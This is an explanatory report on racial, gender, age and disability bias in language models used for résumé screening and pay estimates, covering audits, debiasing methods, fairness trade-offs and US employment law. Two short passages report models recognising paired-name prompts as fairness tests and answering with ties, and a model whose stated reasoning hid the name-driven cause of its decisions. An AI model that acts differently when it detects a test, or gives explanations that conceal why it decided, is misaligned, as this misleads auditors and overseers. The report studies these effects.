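Gao and colleagues suggest that pretraining gave models a preference for white names, and that post-training first overcorrected this and later made models more neutral. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had offered a similar hypothesis after finding that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Neither study tested this by comparing a base model with its post-trained version, but two other groups did in 2026.

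Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made models choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices per model. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and whether they had a disability. The candidates in a pair also had different qualifications, so the researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how much each qualification and each characteristic counted. Ten of the post-trained models had a base version to compare them with. The published changes imply these averages for the ten pairs:

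| Candidate | Odds of selection, base models | Odds of selection, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | +3% | +13% |
| Black, compared with white | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −3% | −8% |

Odds 13 percent higher mean that a model would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates, and post-training clearly strengthened that preference.

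Much of the increase came from models responding more strongly to applicants' qualifications as well as their identity. The base models hardly responded to qualifications, so their choices were close to random. After post-training, the weights on qualifications were 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The advantage for women grew slightly more, about fivefold, while the disability penalty grew by a factor of two and a half and so shrank relative to the weight on a qualification. Wang and colleagues are right that post-training amplifies the role of identity, but the role of qualifications grew almost as much, proportionally, as those of sex and race, and more than that of disability.

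Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, signalled race and sex through applicants' names, which is closer to how a recruiter learns them. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models, each from a different developer, by having them choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. Post-training raised the callback rate of Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average, but a few models account for most of this. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 were 7.1 and 6.5 points less likely to call back Black applicants, and post-training almost eliminated both gaps. Without those two models, the average shift for race is close to zero. Without Nemotron Nano 3, the average shift for women falls from 1.1 to 0.5 points, which is still larger than chance would explain.

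The hypothesis therefore fits two of the ten families well. Neither study found that base models generally preferred white applicants, a preference that post-training could then have reversed. However, a model that chooses almost at random may have learned associations that its choices don't show. Neither study included GPT-3.5-turbo, so the origin of its preference for white names remains unknown.

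### Higher salaries for men

Results can differ when a model estimates pay. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The male versions received a higher average salary than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent.

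The versions differed in more than the name. In the study's example, the woman is "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man is "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A model might assign higher pay to a technical lead than to a people manager regardless of sex, so the researchers took 300 of the résumés and made two crossed versions of each. One combined the man's name, honorific and pronouns with the woman's descriptions, and the other did the reverse.

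Let the capital letter stand for the name line and the small letter for the descriptions, so that Mf is the salary for a man's name line with a woman's descriptions. The two effects are

name line = ½[(Mm − Fm) + (Mf − Ff)]

descriptions = ½[(Mm − Mf) + (Fm − Ff)]

In an invented example, Ff is $80,000, Mf is $80,800, Fm is $81,200 and Mm is $82,000. The name line adds $800 and the descriptions add $1,200. These add up to the $2,000 difference between the original versions because the terms for the crossed versions cancel when the two formulas are added.

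The table gives the measured effects in the ordinary recruiter's role, as percentages of the original female version's salary. GPT-3.5 is missing because it had been retired.

| Model | Name line | Descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

*Could be due to chance.

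In the senior expert's role, the name line reliably raised the salary only in Llama, by 1.99 percent. The descriptions mattered for every model in both roles. Because the descriptions are partly a stereotype and partly a claim about the person's work, a response to them is weaker evidence of sex discrimination than a response to the name.

This resolves the conflict with Gao's results for GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested. The model favoured women for interviews, and its higher salary for men came from the descriptions, with no detectable effect from the name.

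In other models, the result seems to depend on the task. Using the same résumés and the same kind of name signal, Gerszberg and colleagues found that most models hired women more often and rated them as better qualified but offered them lower pay. GPT-4 and Gemini were the exceptions on pay, and the largest overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. Results may differ by task because a hiring decision resembles the discrimination cases that developers train models to avoid, while a salary estimate resembles a prediction about a labour market in which men earn more. None of these studies tested that explanation.

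Race had a less consistent effect on salary. In the ordinary recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups showed a reliable difference for GPT-3.5, and none did for Llama. Asian versions ranked highest on average, and white and Native American versions lowest. However, when tested, the models identified the intended group for only 8 percent of the white versions, so their low ranking is hard to interpret as a response to whiteness.

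### How the test changes the answer

An audit that records only yes-or-no decisions can miss changes in how a model rates an applicant. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. MiniMax-M3 lowered its score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. A yes-or-no audit could also miss a penalty for an applicant's name.

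Forcing a model to choose between two applicants can make bias look larger than it is, because even a trivial preference decides the outcome. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models pairs of Australian résumés that differed only in a section on community activities and interests, which hinted at the applicant's background. When a model had to pick one, applicants from minority backgrounds appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo applicants. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94 percent of the pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared.

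The order of candidates can also affect a model's choice when it sees several at once. In Chen and Xiao's forced-choice tests, the models mostly picked the candidate listed first. All four models Roy tested favoured the second of two. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Unless an audit balances the order, this position bias can look like a preference between groups.

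An audit's result also depends on which résumés it compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones and found that some models scored applicants higher when a name was included, while others scored them lower. One Claude model rated Black, Hispanic and white applicants all higher than the nameless applicant for a finance job. An audit that compared only Black names with the nameless version would have appeared to show a preference for Black applicants.

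Instructions can widen or narrow a gap. In eight of Keita's ten combinations, the salary gap was larger when the prompt told the model to judge by the name alone, even though the model still had the whole résumé. Realistic details about the employer can also matter. Keita's paper cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which adding such details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

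Gerszberg and colleagues report that asking older models to give reasons made them 15 to 40 percent less likely to hire anyone and did not consistently reduce the difference between men and women. The built-in reasoning of later models is a different procedure, and it weakened some stereotypes in Apsel and Jones's word tests. Gao and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, so their results may not apply to an employer that leaves it on.

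### What the newest models do

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested several of these explanations together. They gave five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5) job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients, all with names that signalled race and sex. The models rated one case at a time, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases with ties allowed.

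None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points and could easily be chance. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race.

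An audit may find no bias because it is too weak to detect it. To test for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the rankings of patients and checked whether their analysis could find them. It estimated a disparity of half a place as 0.48 places, but could not reliably detect one of a tenth of a place or less. For hiring, they collected more data and could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than about a twentieth of a place. They used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, so the result may not hold for every kind of résumé.

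They also asked the models what each request was for. When four candidates had the same application but different names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time and always declared a tie. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. When the applications varied in quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and the rankings still showed no detectable gap. Gao's models received one profile at a time, without the matching applicant for comparison.

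*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) audited GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models scored 572 résumés against job descriptions, with reasoning turned on. The researchers then added a name that signalled sex, ethnicity or origin, or stated one of these outright. No group's average score differed from the reference group's by more than 0.33 points out of 100, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

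The models also scored the same résumé differently from run to run. The researchers ran each model seven times on the original résumés and made a reference shortlist of the five candidates with the best average scores for each job. In a typical run, GPT-6 Luna's top five left out 30 percent of the reference shortlist, and GPT-6.1 Sol's left out 18 percent. Adding a demographic cue pushed out between 4 and 15 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's original top five, a smaller share than an ordinary rerun did. Random variation of this size can hide a small bias. It is also a problem in itself, because a candidate can lose a place on the shortlist by chance.

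These two audits are the best guide to current models, although they do not cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. They suggest that an applicant's name now affects average scores much less than the older studies imply.

### Age and disability

In Wang's experiment, the post-trained models overall selected disabled applicants about 6 percent less often than others, whereas a review of field experiments put human employers' penalty at 41 percent. Every post-trained model preferred women, but some favored disabled applicants and others disfavored them.

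Wang and colleagues looked for a cause of the penalty in Olmo 3's public post-training data. In the safety portion, 4.6 percent of examples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8 percent for gender and 5.1 percent for race. Examples that argued for disabled people's equal standing were 34 percent rarer than equivalent examples about gender and 40 percent rarer than those about race. This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it by adding the missing examples and retraining the model.

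The findings on age are more consistent. Bone and colleagues signalled age through graduation dates, which implied that applicants were either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old. All ten post-trained models were less likely to choose the older applicant, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training widened this gap in eight of the models, and by an average of 3.6 points across all ten. In Granite 4, the gap grew from zero to 10 points. Results from intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that the gap widens when the model learns to imitate example answers, which is also when it improves most at picking qualified candidates.

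Age is hard to test separately from experience. Changing only the graduation date gives a 50-year-old the same listed career as a 28-year-old, so a model may be reacting to the missing years as well as to age. In Guilbeault's study, GPT-4o mini gave older applicants higher scores, but their résumés also listed more experience. Both results could hold if models score experience highly and mark down older people who list little experience for their age. Many people who changed careers or cared for relatives have résumés like this, so the penalty would matter even if age itself was not the cause.

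### From a model to a hiring system

Most of these audits send a general-purpose model a short prompt written by the researchers, but an employer's software may add its own instructions, remove names, or combine the model's score with other information. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a recruitment model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Its scores hardly changed between runs, so the test could detect even tiny effects. Applicants with women's names scored 0.16 points out of 100 higher than those with men's names, and applicants with Black names scored 0.24 points higher than those with white names. The largest effect was a 0.37-point advantage for applicants whose résumés stated an African origin over those whose résumés stated a North American one. Effects this small would mostly matter to candidates near the cutoff for a shortlist.

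A résumé without a name can still contain hints of the applicant's background that a model could react to. In Chen and Xiao's study, models correctly identified the background suggested by an applicant's activities and interests about 76 percent of the time, although the résumés gave no name and listed only English as a language. When the hints were subtle, the rate ranged from 9 to 69 percent depending on the model. The models' scores for minority and Anglo applicants still differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so recognising someone's background did not lead to a noticeable penalty.

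Human review does not necessarily correct a biased recommendation. In a later experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI systems. They showed little racial bias without recommendations, but when the system's recommendations were biased, they followed them.

Finally, many employers may use the same few models. Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently. An average applicant then has about a 1 percent chance of rejection by at least nine of them. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer, they all reject the same half of the applicants. Among the ten base models that Bone and colleagues tested, at least nine rejected the same applicant in 5.6 percent of cases. Post-training raised the figure to 17.3 percent, mainly because the models agreed more about who was qualified. After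 post-training, the figure was 20.1 percent for the older applicants and 14.5 percent for the younger ones. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination varied widely between companies, so an applicant whom one employer treated unfairly could try another. Trying another employer helps an older applicant less if that employer's software has learned the same preference.

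## Can the bias be removed?

Developers can often reduce a bias they have measured, but none of the usual methods works everywhere. Deleting sex or race from the data leaves other features that predict them. Telling a language model to be fair can work in a simple test but fail when the prompt describes a real employer. Editing the model's internal activity has worked better in the few models where researchers have tried it.

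### Deleting sex or race

Suppose half of a company's applicants are women, and its recruiters hired 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the equally qualified women. A developer deletes the column for sex and trains a model on the rest. The résumés still contain clues to the applicant's sex, such as verbs, sports and courses, and each clue is right 60 percent of the time. If the clues are independent, the majority of 11 clues is right 75.3 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

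Let a be the share of résumés on which the majority is right. If the model learns one hiring rate for résumés that look male and another for those that look female, the rates are 30a + 20(1 − a) percent and 20a + 30(1 − a) percent. Averaged over the real men and women, the model's scores differ by

10(2a − 1)² percentage points

| What the model can use | Résumés that look like the right sex | Gap that remains (points) |
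|---|---|---|
| 1 clue | 60% | 0.4 |
| 11 clues | 75.3% | 2.6 |
| 101 clues | 98% | 9.2 |
| The column for sex | 100% | 10.0 |

Removing a few of the 101 clues would barely change the result, so Amazon could not be sure its models were neutral after editing out particular terms.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, tested the deletion of names and pronouns on 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which named the occupation, and trained three kinds of classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. With names and pronouns left in, the simplest classifier correctly classified 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6 percent of all the surgeons but 11.6 percent of those correctly classified. If a recruiter then searched that smaller group with an equally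 skewed classifier, women's share would fall to about 9 percent.

The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The classifiers stayed about as accurate, and the gaps between men and women shrank, but some were still large. The classifiers still tended to miss women in occupations with few women. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

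Separate programs could still identify the person's sex from the cleaned text 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the main clues, but too many words had some connection with sex to delete them all. Cleaning only the training data can also fail. One network had never seen "she" in training, yet gave the word a lot of weight in a new biography because its word vectors already linked "she" to words it had learned to use.

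Some of the remaining gap may not be discrimination. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women may specialise in different parts of an occupation or describe themselves differently.

In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, too, deleting names would have removed only part of the gap between men and women, because much of it came from descriptive wording such as "people manager".

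### Removing gender from word vectors

Word vectors have a direction that runs from "he" to "she", so an obvious repair is to remove it. Bolukbasi's team, which had found the stereotyped analogies, did this for every word that is not gendered by definition. If g is the gender direction, with a length of 1, the repair replaces a word's vector w with

w − (w · g)g

In an invented example, each word's vector has two numbers, and the first is the word's position on the gender scale. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.7), "receptionist" is (0.5, 0.8) and "captain" is (−0.6, −0.7). The repair sets the first number to zero. "Nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together, at 0.7 and 0.8, and "captain" is still far from both, at −0.7. Anyone who knows that "nurse" is stereotypically female can still guess from the remaining numbers that "receptionist" is too.

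Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in real vectors. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards men before the repair and the 500 that leaned most towards women. A program with no information about gender then sorted the repaired vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the repair. They also tested a 2018 method that trains vectors to concentrate gender in a single number, which the user can discard. With that method, the groups matched for 85.6 percent of the words.

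A classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words also correctly predicted the leanings of 89 percent of 4,000 others after Bolukbasi's repair, and 97 percent after the 2018 method. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's associations but is not their source, so removing it mostly hides them. A résumé classifier could still learn from past hiring to prefer one cluster of words over the other.

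The study used the most gendered words in the vocabulary, which are the easiest to regroup, and it did not test any decisions. It shows that the information survives, but not how much harm it would do in a particular program.

### Qualifications and proxies

A gap between groups can come from proxies or from real differences in education and experience. A paired-résumé audit cannot separate these, because it gives both applicants the same qualifications. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) instead built 60,884 artificial résumés in which the groups differ roughly as they do in the American workforce. They took sex, race, age, state and education from a census survey of people in five occupations, and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. They then added names typical of each person's sex, age and race.

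Language models scored every résumé from 0 to 100 for suitability. The researchers split the difference between two groups' average scores into three parts:

total = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and experience count as qualifications, and names and home states count as proxies. The effect through qualifications is how much the average score would change if one group had the other's education and experience and everything else stayed the same. The direct effect is what remains after accounting for both qualifications and proxies.

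If men gain 2 points through qualifications and 1 through proxies but lose 3 directly, the total gap is zero, and an audit that compares average scores would not detect a problem. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out like this in 6 of the study's 120 tests. The tests covered sex and race, with several résumé formats and models from 2023 to 2025. In 53 of the 120, qualifications and proxies both had a detectable effect, so a single figure for the gap would have mixed the two.

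In 49 of 80 tests on résumés that had no photograph and did not state sex or race, the applicant's sex or race still had a direct effect on the score. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that models infer sex or race from details such as names and then use it. But the effect of a name should count as an effect through proxies, not a direct one, and the rules that generated these résumés left little else that could reveal a person's sex. To keep their estimates stable, the researchers merged the values of features that have many categories, probably including names, so some of the "direct" effect may come from information in the names that the analysis lost. Either way, leaving sex and race off the résumé did not make the scores independent of them.

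Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size. Separating qualifications from proxies also requires judgement. Women may have fewer years of experience because earlier employers turned them down, and a home state may matter for a job that needs a local licence.

### Telling a model to be fair

An employer that uses a commercial chatbot usually cannot retrain it, but can add an instruction to the prompt. Gerszberg and colleagues told older models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The instruction did not consistently narrow the differences between men and women in hiring, ratings or pay. With one of the prompts meant to reduce bias, a version of Llama 2 was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as an otherwise identical man.

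Other researchers had found that warnings against bias worked well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether such warnings still worked in a prompt closer to one an employer might write. They varied the name and pronouns on 111 real information technology résumés to signal a Black or white, male or female applicant, and the model had to decide whether to interview the person.

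Every prompt included one of four warnings. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and another told it to look for hidden assumptions. A third prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups. The longest was a three-paragraph argument that favouring any group replaces one bias with another.

The gaps were close to zero when the models were given only a basic prompt and a warning. The researchers then added an employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap across all the settings was 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 points with a single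 warning.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black or female applicants. The gaps were generally smaller for sex than for race. Meta's text included passages about diversity that might have explained why the gaps favoured these groups, but gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted those passages.

The gaps were also hard to predict. When the prompt used Meta's description, asking the three commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the race gap. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent.

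Stricter selection may be part of the explanation. In the basic test, the four open-weight models accepted 86 to 95 percent of applicants, which left few applicants close enough to rejection for a name to matter. In the realistic test, Mistral Small accepted only 40 percent. An audit in which nearly everyone gets an interview can therefore miss a bias that would appear in a competitive search.

Reading the models' explanations did not help. In one test, changing the name changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. One of these résumés described a long career in military information technology. Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but rejected Todd Baker, citing the lack of modern technology experience.

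### Editing a model's activity

Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal computations of the open-weight models. They ran each model on artificial texts about people of different races and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. They used the difference between the average activations for Black and white people as a direction for race, and found a direction for sex in the same way.

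While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to the midpoint between the two groups. For a single direction, the new activation is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If the groups' averages along u are 2 and 6, then b is 4, and an activation at 5.5 moves to 4. The part of the activation at right angles to u stays the same. Setting the position along u to zero would be simpler, but in early trials this damaged the two Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

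The edit cut the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked on résumés without names, where the only clue to race was an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Before the edit, the models favoured alumni of the Black colleges. The directions came from a separate set of artificial texts, so this is good evidence that the edit affects more than the models' response to particular names.

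The result is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's, even though both repairs work on a direction. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether they could recover gender from the vectors, while Karvonen and Marks tested whether changing a name altered a decision. A network whose decisions don't change with the name can still contain many stereotypes. Karvonen and Marks say, for example, that an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving, and they did not aim to remove such knowledge.

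The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In the realistic test, it also raised Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that explains less than half of this increase, because raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would lift the average by only 6. The edit must have changed other decisions too, and the study did not test whether the extra interviews went to good candidates.

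An employer also needs access to the network's activations, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide. The study covered only men and women and only Black and white applicants. It did not test the edit on age, although every post-trained model in Bone's audit penalised older applicants.

### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Those experiments compared identical résumés, so a fair model should select both groups at the same rate. Real groups of applicants can differ in how many are qualified. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in A and 30 in B are qualified. A perfect predictor selects only the qualified applicants, so it selects A at a higher rate than B.

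An employer with 80 places can instead require equal selection rates, a criterion called demographic parity. It can rank each group separately and take the best 40 from each, or penalise the model during training for any difference in rates. The table compares demographic parity with the perfect predictor, and with an imperfect one that selects 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people in each group. Each cell gives the figure for A, then for B.

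| | Perfect predictor | Perfect predictor with equal rates | Imperfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 50, 30 | 40, 40 | 50, 38 |
| Share of qualified people selected | 100%, 100% | 80%, 100% | 80%, 80% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 100%, 100% | 100%, 75% | 80%, 63% |

If the employer selects both groups at the same rate, it rejects ten qualified people from A and accepts ten unqualified people from B. The imperfect predictor gives qualified people in both groups the same chance of selection, known as equal opportunity. But it selects the groups at different rates, and a selected person from B is less likely to be qualified than one from A. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but it cannot equalise all three rows as long as the groups differ and the predictor makes both kinds of error.

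One argument for equal rates is that the 30 percent may be wrong. If "qualified" means a good rating from past supervisors, the figure reflects any prejudice those supervisors had. Or the figure may be accurate but result from earlier exclusion. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a principle from political philosophy that people should not take harmful actions that build on and add to injustices others have already suffered. An employer using a perfect predictor would violate this principle if B's applicants were less qualified because earlier employers had refused to train them. Equal rates are also easy to check, because doing so requires no record of who was qualified.

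The argument for equal treatment is that the ten qualified people from A lose their places because of their group, though they may have had no part in the earlier exclusion. Equal rates do not guarantee good treatment of B either. An employer could meet the requirement by choosing B's 40 at random, in which case only about 12 would be qualified. The rule can also harm B later, because a model trained on how the selected people performed would learn to score B lower.

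A compromise is to require equal rates only among people with similar qualifications. The perfect predictor passes this test, but people then have to agree on which qualifications matter.

The choice depends on why the groups differ. If the label is faulty, correcting it is better than adjusting the results. An employer can look for the fault by interviewing some people the model would reject. If the difference is real, equal rates mean passing over some qualified people, and the employer needs to justify doing so.

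Checking either kind of fairness requires the information that deletion removes. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking jobseekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers later measured gender bias there for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), they had to infer many people's gender from their first names.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

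Many employers expect a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

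Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences of three real embedding models. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

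| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the simulated AI favoured white candidates 74 percent of the time and participants did so 75 percent of the time. They resisted severe bias only slightly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor made different choices after seeing them.

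The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in some real searches. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't mean picking a weaker one, and each participant saw too few shortlists to notice a pattern easily. Most participants were not professional recruiters. In 15 percent of trials, participants picked the unqualified candidate, and the researchers dropped those trials.

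Some participants first took an implicit association test that paired racial groups with high or low status. The university's summary says this reduced bias by 13 percent, but the paper describes only a trend of about 13 percent towards choices that went against stereotypes. The order of the tasks mattered overall, but none of the comparisons between specific conditions was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for using such tests as training.

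Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They report that participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases and were no more likely to overrule it when it was discriminatory. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), advice from the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

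Explanations may not help if reviewers have a reason to ignore them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School. People acting as loan officers could find out why an AI had rated one borrower riskier than another, but many chose not to, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment.

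The evidence from Jobindex is more encouraging. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a job, and since 2023 a recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 searches over 27 months and compared the rates at which women and men in the database reached each stage. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means women were under-represented.

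| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The recommender's top choices | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| — chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| — found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted relatively more women than the recommender alone would have, both from the list and in their own searches. These recruiters could search for other candidates, whereas participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had to choose from five résumés.

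Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest shortlists. The evidence for that is weaker, because recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on the type of job and how hard it seemed. The paper's text also overstates the advantage over recruiters who skipped the list. It gives a difference of 0.063, but the averages it reports, 0.854 and 0.813, differ by 0.041.

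The ratios compare people across all occupations in the database, so a low figure could partly reflect many vacancies in male-dominated fields. When Kaya and Bogers looked at each of 87 job categories separately, they found that recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13. Men were over-represented even in childcare, where women had 64 percent of the CVs.

Balancing the list before a recruiter sees it does not always solve the problem either. Kaya and Bogers cite an earlier study in which people chose from AI-generated shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. The gender gap narrowed in some occupations but persisted in others where the reviewers had strong preferences of their own.

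## Who is liable when hiring software discriminates?

In the United States, an employer can be liable when the software it uses to choose employees discriminates, even if it bought the software from another company and did not mean to discriminate. Since 2024, a federal court in California has also let job applicants sue a software supplier directly. No court has yet decided whether that supplier's tools discriminate, and the federal government now opposes much of the legal theory behind such cases.

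### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate laws protect disabled people and people aged 40 or over. An employer can break these laws through disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It can also break them through disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent.

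The program at St George's applied a fixed penalty to non-European names, which would clearly be disparate treatment under American law. A model that learns to penalise the word "women's" is harder to classify, because its developers may not have wanted the penalty or known about it. Applicants who cannot prove intent have to rely on disparate impact.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test for some jobs. Neither requirement was significantly related to performance in the job, and both excluded Black people disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the company still lost. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets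 out the steps a case now follows:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For a résumé screener, the second step depends heavily on what the tool was trained to predict. An employer can defend a tool that accurately predicts who will do well in the job. If the tool instead predicts whom past recruiters chose, its accuracy shows only that it matches their choices.

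### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a difference in selection rates must be to show disparate impact. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

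| Selection rates | Gap (points) | Impact ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 10 | 0.67 | Fails |
| 50% and 48% | 2 | 0.96 | Passes |
| 8% and 6% | 2 | 0.75 | Fails |
| 98% and 96% | 2 | 0.98 | Passes |

The same two-point gap can pass or fail, depending on how selective the employer is. In the last row, the employer rejects the second group twice as often as the first, but the ratio of their selection rates is almost 1.

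A measurable bias can therefore pass the test. The racial gap that Kline and colleagues measured at large employers gives a ratio of 0.92, which passes even though the names on the applications caused the gap. Most gaps that audits have found in recent language models are no larger. A small gap still affects many people if the software is widely used. Among a million applicants from the disadvantaged group, a gap of two percentage points affects 20,000 people.

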